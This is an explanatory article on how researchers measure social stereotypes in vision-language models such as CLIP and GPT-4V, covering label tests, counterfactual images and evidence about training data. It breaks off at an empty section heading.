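# Social stereotypes in vision-language models such as CLIP and GPT-4V

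## How do CLIP and GPT-4V describe people, and how is a stereotype measured?

Vision-language models are AI systems that handle pictures and text together. Some match a picture with the words that fit it best, while others take a picture and a question and write an answer. When the picture shows a person, either kind of model can add something the picture doesn't show, such as a criminal past, a low income or a bad temper. If what it adds depends on the person's apparent race, gender, age or body type, the model has reproduced a social stereotype. Researchers have tested for this since 2021, when OpenAI published its CLIP model, and they now also test recent chat models such as GPT-5.

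### How CLIP scores a photograph

CLIP is a contrastive model that scores how well an image and a text match. It does not generate text. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the encoders together on images from the internet and their accompanying text. Training moved each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

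To sort photographs with CLIP, a user types in a list of labels. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those labels. Software puts each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a criminal", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the photograph. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and each sentence's vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

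The last steps turn similarities into probabilities. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, a scale factor multiplies every similarity. The model learns this factor in training, and OpenAI capped it at 100. A function called softmax then converts the results into shares of a whole. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, use the same calculation for a test that labels people. If $s_j$ is the similarity for label $j$, its probability is

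$$p_j = \frac{\exp(100\, s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(100\, s_k)}$$

The sum runs over every label on the list, so the probabilities always add up to one.

In an invented example, a photograph of a young man has a similarity of 0.25 with the label "criminal", 0.24 with "man" and 0.20 with "animal". Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 25, 24 and 20. The exponentials of these scores, relative to that of "criminal", are 1, 0.368 and 0.007, which add up to about 1.375. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after the user adds the label "child".

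| Label | Similarity | Probability with three labels | Probability with "child" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| criminal | 0.25 | 73% | 24% |
| man | 0.24 | 27% | 9% |
| animal | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| child | 0.26 | not on the list | 66% |

Tiny differences in similarity can decide the label. "Criminal" scores only 0.01 higher than "man", but the factor of 100 turns that difference into odds of 2.7 to 1. The 73% therefore measures how well "criminal" matches the image relative to the two other labels, not the chance that the man is a criminal or how well the word fits him.

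The list of labels matters just as much. Adding "child" cut the probability of "criminal" by two thirds, even though the similarity of "criminal" stayed at 0.25. Researchers call the choice of labels class design, and it shapes every test of this kind, including the one OpenAI ran on CLIP in 2021. Birhane and colleagues took seven labels from that test, among them "animal", "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal", and added an eighth, "human being". The first seven all demean the person, and one of them ranks first whenever "human being" scores low. Comparisons between groups on the same list can still be informative, but the absolute rates mean little apart from that list.

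### What changes with a chat model

GPT-4V, which OpenAI released widely in September 2023, is a chat model: a language model that also takes images and replies in free text. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, describe the usual build. A vision encoder, often CLIP's own, turns the picture into vectors. The language model takes these in together with the user's prompt and writes a reply piece by piece. A stereotype can therefore come in through the encoder's representation of the picture or through what the language model has learned from text. (LLaVA and the other open models in their study work this way; OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's architecture.)

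A chat model isn't limited to a fixed list of replies, so it can attribute any job, temperament or childhood to a person. It can also refuse to answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the model, GPT-4V first learned to predict the next word in documents, then learned from human feedback to give replies that people preferred. OpenAI added training examples in which the right reply was a refusal. One pairs a photograph of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?", and the desired answer is a short apology.

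CLIP cannot decline to answer, because its probabilities must add up to one and some label always ranks highest. Refusals make stereotypes harder to measure, since a model that declines to answer may still carry the association, and a count of stereotyped answers will miss it. Refusals also deprive users of information they want. GPT-4V powers a tool that describes blind people's surroundings from their phone photographs. By September 2023, the tool's 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, and OpenAI reports that they repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces.

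### Stereotype, denigration and ungrounded inference

A stereotype is a belief about a group that is applied to an individual because that person seems to belong to it. In a model's output, it appears as a label, trait or life story associated with the perceived group. Flattering stereotypes count too. Howard and colleagues include "studious" for young Asian people, because such praise also pushes people into set roles.

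Denigration is demeaning output about a person, such as "animal" for a photograph of a man. OpenAI uses "ungrounded inference" to mean a claim that neither the image nor the prompt justifies. Its examples are answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?". Images vary in how much evidence they give of a person's job. A photograph of a woman performing surgery is decent evidence, while a passport photograph is none. The terms overlap, but an ungrounded inference is not always a stereotype. For example, a model that answered "accountant" for every portrait would make ungrounded inferences without stereotyping anyone.

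A single reply can be enough to show denigration or an ungrounded inference. Stereotyping is harder to detect from one reply, because detecting it requires comparing the reply with what the model would have written about a person of another race or gender in the same picture.

In these comparisons, race and gender nearly always mean *perceived* race and gender. For FairFace, a set of 97,698 face photographs, three online workers judged each photograph and the majority decided the label. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which describes this procedure, uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that the labels are annotators' judgments. Howard and colleagues use synthetic pictures, where the label "Black woman" means that an image generator was given those words as a prompt.

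### Comparing photographs, or changing one thing in them

The simplest test compares a model's outputs for photographs of people from different groups. OpenAI's label test of CLIP did this with FairFace. But ordinary photographs differ in much more than the face. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists background, clothing, pose, lighting and image quality among the things that can vary along with race and gender. If the men in a collection wear suits more often than the women, a model that guesses higher salaries for the men may be responding to the suits.

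Standardised portraits remove part of this problem. Birhane and colleagues used the Chicago Face Dataset, in which 597 people wear the same grey T-shirt under controlled lighting. These people chose their own race and gender labels from a short list, so the labels are self-reported rather than perceived. The faces themselves still differ, and a plain frontal portrait resembles a police booking photograph, which could plausibly raise the score for "criminal" for everyone.

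Researchers can measure stereotypes with counterfactual images, which are alike except for the perceived race, gender or body type of the person shown. They give the model each image with the same prompt. Differences in the replies, beyond random variation, should then come from the feature that changed. Howard and colleagues ran this test with 171,000 synthetic images of people in various occupations, using prompts that never mention the attributes being varied. Each set of images varies two attributes together, such as race and gender, which lets them look for stereotypes about Black women that differ from those about Black men.

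Synthetic pictures may depict groups in biased ways, and they may differ from the photographs that people upload. Chen and colleagues therefore started from 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. They had an image-editing model redraw only the face, in ten versions covering five race groups and two genders, which gave 480 images. Clothes, pose and background stayed the same, and in a quality check 97.9% of the images showed the intended race and gender. This method controls the images more tightly than the others, but it addresses a narrower question, since face edits can't test body type. A new face may also look odd on the old body, but Chen and colleagues checked for such mismatches and concluded that they did not drive the results.

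Researchers still have to turn the model's replies into numbers. Chen and colleagues partly avoid free text by making the model choose, for example, which of two people earns more. They ask twice, swapping the order of the images, and keep the answer only if the model chooses the same image both times.

For free text, Howard and colleagues use several measures, including one based on Perspective, a tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. They subtract the lowest score in each image set from the highest, so replies scoring 0.05, 0.07 and 0.40 would give 0.35. This measure can detect a model that insults only one group, which an average would hide. But it doesn't identify the group, and random variation alone pushes it above zero because the difference is never negative.

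Another of their measures looks for words that turn up unusually often with one group. Pointwise mutual information compares how often a word $w$ and a group $g$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,g) = \log \frac{P(w,g)}{P(w)\,P(g)}$$

If a word appears in 1% of all replies and in 4% of those about one group, the ratio inside the logarithm is 4. Words with a high ratio may be harmless, so Howard and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI chat model, pick out the ones that could reinforce a stereotype. In a manual check, 82% of its picks were right. The lists still contain "braids" and "gray-haired", which may simply describe what is in the picture.

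### Can an experiment switch someone's race?

Counterfactual images follow the logic of audit studies, in which researchers present employers or officials with candidates who have identical credentials and differ only in a sign of race, such as their name. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the usual reading of these studies, in which discrimination is the effect of changing a person's race while everything else about them stays fixed.

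The objection is that the idea of switching only a person's race, even if it could be done, reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. If race is a social position built up through slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, it affects what a person's other traits mean, so there is no "everything else" to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but on this account they do so because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment.

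Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to AI. They consider the claim that Nora, a mortgage applicant, would have got the loan had she not been Latina. Judging this claim requires imagining Nora with a different race but otherwise unchanged. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a bundle of physical attributes, a view they call scientifically outdated. It is also unclear which imagined world is most similar to ours, and different choices can make the same claim true or false.

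Howard and colleagues agree with all this about people, but reply that the unit in their experiment is an image. The doctor in a synthetic image has no upbringing to alter, and the makers of the images tried to change only the visual signs of race.

The model receives pixels and a prompt, so if its replies change systematically when only the face does, the face seems to be responsible. That doesn't show that the experiment has isolated the effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race often involves perceiving other things about them. They cite studies in which names that readers took to be Black also prompted beliefs about income and criminal records. They write about human decision-makers, but a model trained on human writing could plausibly make similar links.

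This is less of a problem for studying stereotypes than it sounds, because researchers are looking for those links. If changing the face adds "poverty" to the description, the experiment has found a stereotype, whatever one's theory of race. But the images don't show which differences are wrong. Descriptions that include braids for one woman and not for another may both be correct, so someone has to judge that "braids" is acceptable and "poverty" is not.

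## Which stereotypes did tests of CLIP find?

To test CLIP for denigration, OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) had a large version of the model, ViT-L/14, assign each of 10,000 FairFace photographs the label it ranked first from a list of 21. Fourteen labels paired one of FairFace's seven race groups with a gender. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

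CLIP gave 4.9% of the photographs a non-human label. The rates for both kinds of offensive label varied widely with perceived race. Each photograph got only one label, so the last column of the table is the sum of the other two.

| Perceived race | Non-human label | Crime label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
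| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave the non-human labels to Black people at almost twice the rate of any other group. It gave the crime labels more often to White, Indian and Middle Eastern people than to Black people, and more often to men (16.5%) than to women (9.8%).

Later papers blur the two results. Birhane and colleagues write that images of Black people had about a 14% chance of getting one of all seven offensive labels, but the 14% covers only the four non-human ones. For all seven the figure is about 31%, much the same as for White and Indian people. What sets the Black group apart in this test is the kind of insult. It is an old racist one, and Birhane and colleagues recall that Google's photo app labelled two Black people "gorillas" in 2015. (Agarwal and colleagues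 don't report how many photographs got "animal" and how many got the name of an ape.)

The list of labels may partly explain why CLIP gave White people crime labels surprisingly often. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, checked whether a smaller version of CLIP matched FairFace photographs better with a plain phrase such as "a photo of a person" or with one that also named the race. The plain phrase was the better match for 54% of White faces but only about 4% of Black or Asian ones. If "white" is a weak match for White faces, a crime label can outscore it more easily. CLIP could then give White people many crime labels without associating whiteness with crime. In the test by Birhane and colleagues, which used other models and had no race labels on the list, Black and Latino faces got "criminal" most often.

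*DataComp* (2023) repeats OpenAI's test on two newer models of the same type, trained on different web images. Neither model gave a non-human label to more than 0.1% of any race group in FairFace. *DataComp* ran the non-human and crime labels as two separate lists, so the models had fewer alternatives to the non-human labels than in OpenAI's version. An easier test therefore doesn't explain the low rates.

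Crime labels remained common, but the most affected groups changed. One model, trained on images with blurred faces, gave them to 24.3% of White people and 4.4% of Black people. The other, which was also trained on unblurred faces, gave them to 35.3% of Southeast Asian and 30.9% of East Asian people, the two groups that CLIP had labelled least often. So the ranking in OpenAI's crime column seems specific to one model and one list of labels, and shouldn't be generalized to all CLIP-style models.

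### What adding "child" changed

People under 20 received both kinds of offensive label more often than adults. Agarwal and colleagues suspected this was because the list had no label for children, so they added "child" and ran the test again. The combined rate of non-human and crime labels fell from 30.3% to 2.3% for ages 0 to 2, from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. For people in their twenties it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%, and for older age groups it changed by no more than one percentage point.

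This probably happened because the original list described people only as men or women of some race, which fits a toddler badly. When those labels match poorly, the probability of all the others rises, including "animal" and "thief". Most of the offensive labels for young children therefore appeared because the list had no label for children, so they are weak evidence that CLIP associates small children with crime.

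The original list already had a label for an adult of each race and gender in FairFace, but CLIP still chose an offensive one for 10% to 19% of people in the various adult age bands. Adding a neutral label doesn't always help either. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that OpenAI's CLIP gave offensive labels slightly more often than a model trained on LAION-400M in a test that offered "human being" as a label.

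The "child" result also leaves the racial gap unexplained. Agarwal and colleagues broke down the new rates only by age, so their paper doesn't show whether the non-human rate for Black people fell along with the rate for children. CLIP chose from the same list of labels for every photograph, so the list can expose a difference in how closely CLIP matches labels to images, but it can't by itself explain why Black people got non-human labels at seven times the rate of Middle Eastern people.

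There is a practical problem too: people who forget a label may not notice until the model has insulted someone.

### Labels for members of Congress

Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on official-looking photographs of members of the US Congress, following an earlier study of commercial image-recognition services. They used two lists of possible labels, one of 300 occupations and one combining the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photographs. In this test they kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, as a photo-tagging tool might, and compared thresholds of 4% and 0.5%.

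With the occupation labels and the 4% threshold, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman", which are good answers. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An equal split among 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so a label can pass the lower threshold even if CLIP rates it very unlikely. The difference between men and women is still informative because everyone in the photographs had the same job.

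The combined list produced a gender gap even at a threshold of 4%. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". At a threshold of 0.5%, it also attached appearance words to men, such as "suit" and "tie". "Blonde" may be an accurate description, so the stereotype is mainly in which accurate labels CLIP ranks highly for each gender. But these are ordinary photographs, and clothing or pose could account for some of the difference.

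### Who appears in a search for "doctor"?

CLIP can also rank images by how well they match a text, as an image search would. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with synthetic images of people, and created the 171,000 images that the later study of chat models reused.

They began with captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Each caption combined one of 260 occupations with two attributes, drawn from six races, two genders and five physical descriptions (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Each combination was written with four different openings, for a total of 54,080 captions. Captions that differed only in their attributes formed a set, so a set that varied race and gender had 12 captions.

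Howard and colleagues then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 100 versions of each set. Changing one word of a prompt normally changes the whole scene, so they reused the generator's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to parts of the picture, across all the images in a set. This kept the room and pose roughly the same while the person changed.

This gave 5.4 million images, and filters removed about 97% of them. The first filter used CLIP to discard sets in which an image matched its caption poorly or differed too much from the others. A second removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, and a third used CLIP to check that the intended attributes were recognisable. The final collection has 170,832 images covering 158 occupations. In a manual check of race-gender images, 90.8% showed the right person and job before the third filter and 97.5% did after it.

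The images still have flaws. For "football players", the generator drew White, Black and Latino people playing American football, but Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people playing soccer. More seriously, Howard and colleagues used CLIP to help choose the images they then tested it on. They got similar results before and after applying the last two filters, but both sets of images had already passed the first filter.

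For the test, six models received prompts that named only the occupation, such as "a doctor". The models were CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source reproduction of it), ALIP, FLAVA, LaCLIP and SLIP. For race and gender together, Howard and colleagues took each model's top 12 images and calculated

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \log \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the top 12 and $q_g$ is the share it should have, here one twelfth. If the best-represented group takes four places, its share is four times too large and MaxSkew is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

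In a sample of occupations, the average MaxSkew was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP. Howard and colleagues conclude that all six models are significantly skewed, but chance alone can also produce high values. Twelve images drawn at random from a large pool with equal numbers of each group have an average MaxSkew of about 1.02, because some group nearly always appears more than once. CLIP's rankings were not random, since for several occupations it returned every group exactly once, which would happen by chance in about one in 19,000 draws. Even so, an average of 1.02 doesn't by itself show that CLIP favours any group.

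A measure that shows the direction of the difference is more useful, since chance differences should roughly cancel out over many occupations. On a scale where 0 means as many men as women and positive values mean more men, OpenCLIP averaged 0.50, LaCLIP 0.47 and SLIP 0.41, so all three clearly favoured men. ALIP (0.01) and FLAVA (−0.02) were close to balanced. CLIP leaned slightly towards women (−0.12), which is surprising given the Congress test.

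The results for "doctor" show why Howard and colleagues wanted to vary race and gender together. OpenCLIP strongly favoured Asian men, while SLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP favoured Indian men, so these models all favoured men but differed in which race they favoured. CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. The absence of Black women is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because a random draw of 12 images would miss any given group about 35% of the time.

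Howard and colleagues also trained CLIP further on most of the occupations and tested it on the rest. Its average MaxSkew for race and gender fell from 1.02 to 0.77, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell from 59.3% to 55.4%. The gender lean on these occupations reversed direction, from −0.19 to 0.13.

### Smiles and social judgments

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled 374 words in ten categories of bias to test CLIP. Hausladen and colleagues instead took their adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge each other. These adjectives cover warmth ("friendly"), competence ("skilled"), agency ("powerful" or "meek"), communion ("sincere" or "dishonest"), and political and religious outlook.

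Their 18,000 synthetic faces come from 100 starting faces. An image generator turned each into six people, a man and a woman of each of three races (Asian, Black and White). It then made 30 pictures of each person, varying age, smile, lighting or pose one at a time. For each adjective, Hausladen and colleagues measured how much it improved CLIP's match with a face:

$$\Delta = \cos(\text{face}, \text{"a friendly person"}) - \cos(\text{face}, \text{"a person"})$$

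This score is calculated without a list of competing labels, so it avoids the class-design problem in OpenAI's test. Subtracting the neutral phrase matters because CLIP matched even "a person" most closely with Asian women and least closely with Black men.

Age, gender and race all changed the scores, but smiling changed them more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Smiles and lighting can therefore skew the results of tests on ordinary photographs, as clothes can.

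When frowning, Black women had the lowest score of any group on seven of the eight scales. On four scales, their scores rose especially steeply with smiling. Their competence score was the lowest of all when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. It also fell more steeply with age than White women's, while men's stayed roughly constant.

Unexpectedly, more smiling raised the scores of Asian and Black women for negative communion, which includes "dishonest" and "unfriendly", but lowered men's scores. This may have more to do with how CLIP handles words than how it handles faces. Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP gives opposite adjectives similar text vectors, so a change that brings a face closer to "friendly" can also bring it closer to "unfriendly". A higher score for one negative trait is therefore weak evidence that CLIP judges a face more negatively overall.

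The age patterns for Black women didn't appear when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of real photographs. They think uncontrolled differences in smiles, lighting and poses hid the patterns. That is plausible given how much these features matter, but something in the synthetic faces could also have created the patterns. Human raters found the edits equally effective across groups, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study covers only one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32.

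### An audit of CLIP and OpenCLIP

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *A Comprehensive Social Bias Audit of Contrastive Vision Language Models*, compared small and large versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP on FairFace and on PATA, a collection of photographs of people in everyday scenes. They tested labels for crime, communion and agency.

Crime labels were the least common problem. No model gave them to more than 13% of the 10,000 FairFace portraits. The highest rate came from CLIP ViT-L/14, the model OpenAI had tested, and it agrees well with OpenAI's figures of 16.5% for men and 9.8% for women. Labels for negative communion were far more common, reaching 62% of portraits with the small CLIP, and labels for negative agency peaked at 36% with the large OpenCLIP trained on 2 billion images. How bad 62% is depends on the word list, since choosing at random would give 50% if half the words were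 negative. Even so, tests that look only for crime labels miss many other negative labels.

The audit's comparisons between models are harder to trust. Al Sahili and colleagues report that the larger CLIP had about a third less gender bias than the smaller one, with little change in racial bias, while in OpenCLIP both biases grew with model size. But in their table, the racial gap in CLIP's crime labels changes by −3.47 on FairFace and +2.05 on PATA between the two sizes, and these changes are not small and go in opposite directions. The table also has two pairs of rows with identical numbers, though the rows in each pair should describe models of different sizes.

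They also tried three ways of reducing bias without retraining the models, but none was consistently the best. In some models, a method that reduced the gender gap in crime labels widened the racial gap. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, and its results contradict the idea that multilingual training reduces bias.

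## Do the stereotypes come from the training data?

OpenAI never released the data it used to train CLIP. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company collected about 400 million image-text pairs by searching for images whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. Outsiders can't check how often the word "criminal" appears with a picture of a Black person in this data. Researchers instead study the public LAION collections and the open versions of CLIP trained on them, though their findings may not apply to OpenAI's model.

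In one sense, the stereotypes have to come from the data. An open version of CLIP starts with random weights, so it can only learn what goes with the word "criminal" from the image-caption pairs it is trained on. It is harder to work out which features of the data produce a stereotype, and whether removing those features would remove the stereotype.

### CLIP's part in building LAION-400M

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M*, a public collection of image-text pairs about as large as OpenAI's. They started from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and extracted images with their alt text, the description in a page's code that screen readers read out to blind people. They dropped very short texts, very small image files and duplicates. Then they used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold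 they chose by inspecting examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

LAION-400M is a sample of the web filtered by CLIP. If CLIP scores a stereotyped caption higher than an accurate one, the stereotyped caption is more likely to end up in the dataset.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested this kind of filter on 12.8 million pairs from the web data behind *DataComp*, keeping the 30% that CLIP scored highest. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned a man than if they mentioned a woman. Pictures that CLIP placed closest to Black faces passed most often, and those closest to Asian faces least often. Hong and colleagues caution that CLIP's own associations may not explain every difference, because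 some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt text. Still, a stereotype in an open model could come from the web or from OpenAI's CLIP.

### Sexual and hateful text in LAION

In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched LAION-400M's online portal for ordinary words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina" and got images from pornographic websites. Some of the images they found showed rape.

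The portal ranks images with CLIP, so its results depend on both the collection and the model. If CLIP ranked pornography first, it could fill a page of results even when it was rare in the collection. Birhane and colleagues recognised this problem and also counted captions, which doesn't require CLIP. They searched the whole collection for three words, then checked whether the caption or web address of each match contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot".

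| Word | Captions with the word | Share with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

LAION's own tags marked less than 1% of all images as unsafe, far below these shares. But those tags, which also relied on CLIP, rated 79% of the "Desi" pairs with a listed term as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the tags missed a lot of pornography or the term list caught a lot of harmless pairs.

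The list is crude. "Hot" can describe food or weather, and if the search matched parts of words, it would also have flagged "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues picked the three words because the portal had repeatedly returned pornography for them. They give no figure for a neutral word such as "woman" or "Italian". The counts make it likely that many captions with "Latina" are sexual, but they don't show that sexual captions are more common with "Latina" than with other words that describe women.

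Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, later compared the amount of hateful text in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, a collection of about 2 billion pairs with English captions. They ran a classifier for racism and misogyny on millions of captions from each, and it flagged 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. They report a rise of about 12%, a cautious estimate of the relative increase; the absolute increase is about one caption in every 2,000. The size of the collection may not be the cause, since LAION's makers also lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

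### Did more data make "criminal" more common?

In a 2024 study, Birhane and colleagues tested 14 open versions of CLIP, each trained on one of these two collections. Each model labelled the 597 standardised portraits with "human being" or one of the seven offensive labels. Several of the 14 are snapshots of the same model at slightly different points in training, so the study effectively compares the collections across three designs: ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32 and the larger ViT-L-14.

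The larger collection made ViT-L-14 label portraits "criminal" much more often. The share rose from 12% to 77% for Black men, from 2% to 71% for Latino men and from 8% to 61% for White men. The paper's abstract gives the first two increases as "65%" and "69%", but these are percentage points.

The paper also breaks down the changes by label. This table shows them for ViT-L-14, in percentage points:

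| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

(The increase for Black men is 63 points here and 65 in the abstract, probably because the two figures use different snapshots of the model.)

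The other five labels didn't change, so the total for crime-related labels rose by as much as "human being" fell. For Black, Latino and White men, that total hardly changed, because "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person". The model trained on less data had already labeled at least 75% of the Latino men suspicious. "Criminal" is arguably the worse insult, but a switch between two similar labels is weak evidence that more data led the model to link these men with crime.

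The results for women are more worrying. Crime-related labels rose by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. They fell for Asian women and men.

The two smaller designs changed in the opposite direction. With the larger collection, ViT-B-16 labeled 49% of Black men "criminal", down from 89%, and ViT-B-32 labeled 80%, down from 99%. Both used "human being" more often for all eight groups.

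Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, wording or model allows for "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative". They add that training settings beyond their control, such as batch size and the number of passes through the data, probably mattered too. They still attribute the harm directly to dataset scaling. That claim seems too strong, since two of the three designs improved.

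Regardless of the size of the training collection, the models labeled Black men "criminal" more often than other men, and Black women more often than other women. This held in all six combinations of model design and collection.

### Who appears with which words?

Captions alone rarely reveal who is in a picture. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues therefore labelled the people in all the images they could still download, about 91% of the collection. They used software to find the people, then used three chat models to label perceived gender and race in a sample. They trained classifiers on the cases where the chat models agreed, then used those classifiers to label about 200 million people in the images.

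Two human annotators checked 648 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the race classifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.638, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. So the classifier is about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about perceived race. The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The race classifier could distort the counts if it relied on the setting in a similar way.

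Girrbach and colleagues then found every caption with at least one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole collection. Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as expected, Black people 51% more often and men 57% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Captions about Middle Eastern people were also the most often negative in tone. Leaving out neutral captions, 40% were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

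A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than someone who committed a crime. Training teaches the model to match the picture with its caption either way, so such captions could still teach it the association.

These counts don't fully match the results of the model tests. OpenAI's CLIP gave crime labels to White people more often than to Middle Eastern or Black people, though OpenAI trained it on different data. The 2024 study of LAION-trained models couldn't test the largest association in the captions, because its portraits have no Middle Eastern category.

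For gender, Girrbach and colleagues compared the data and the model directly. They took 2,261 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", and found the pictures whose captions mention each one. Among those showing only women or only men, they calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M matched each word better with images of women or of men.

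The two measures were closely correlated (0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test images), and a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variance in the model's bias. Results were similar across 12 versions of CLIP, but the correlation was weaker for a second list of more general words, many of them adjectives.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the counts predict 60–70% of the model's gender bias. This figure measures how well the counts explain why some words lean further towards women than others, not how much of the bias the data causes. It can't show whether training amplifies a stereotype, because a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly.

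The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The crime-related captions are a plausible source of the crime labels, but the study doesn't connect the two.

### Comparing models trained on different collections

If the stereotypes come from the training data, models trained on different datasets should differ in bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 contrastive models trained on 26 datasets. The tests measured whether a model associates one group more closely than another with pleasant words or images, for example European Americans more than African Americans. The choice of dataset predicted the bias scores, while model size, architecture and the number of training pairs had no significant effect.

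Eight families of collections had higher scores than CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". The highest scores came from collections filtered by a neural network to improve accuracy. Filtering for accuracy could make social bias worse, as Ghate and colleagues suggest, but part of the increase may have nothing to do with people. Their analysis also included tests that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, and a model that recognises things better will probably score higher on those.

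The evidence on whether the number of training pairs matters is mixed. Among the 43 models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, only those trained on the largest collection reproduced human impressions of how trustworthy a face looks. Some stereotypes may be so subtle that a model needs a lot of data to learn them. If so, an average over many tests would hide the effect of dataset size.

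Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, also found that training data mattered more than model size. They tested how well 194 models resisted misleading cues, and those trained on carefully filtered data did better. This doesn't contradict Ghate and colleagues' result about social groups, because the tasks here were recognising hair colour and types of car.

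All these comparisons are correlational. Developers who switch to another training dataset often change other parts of the training too, and statistical controls may not capture all of these changes.

### Changing the data and training again

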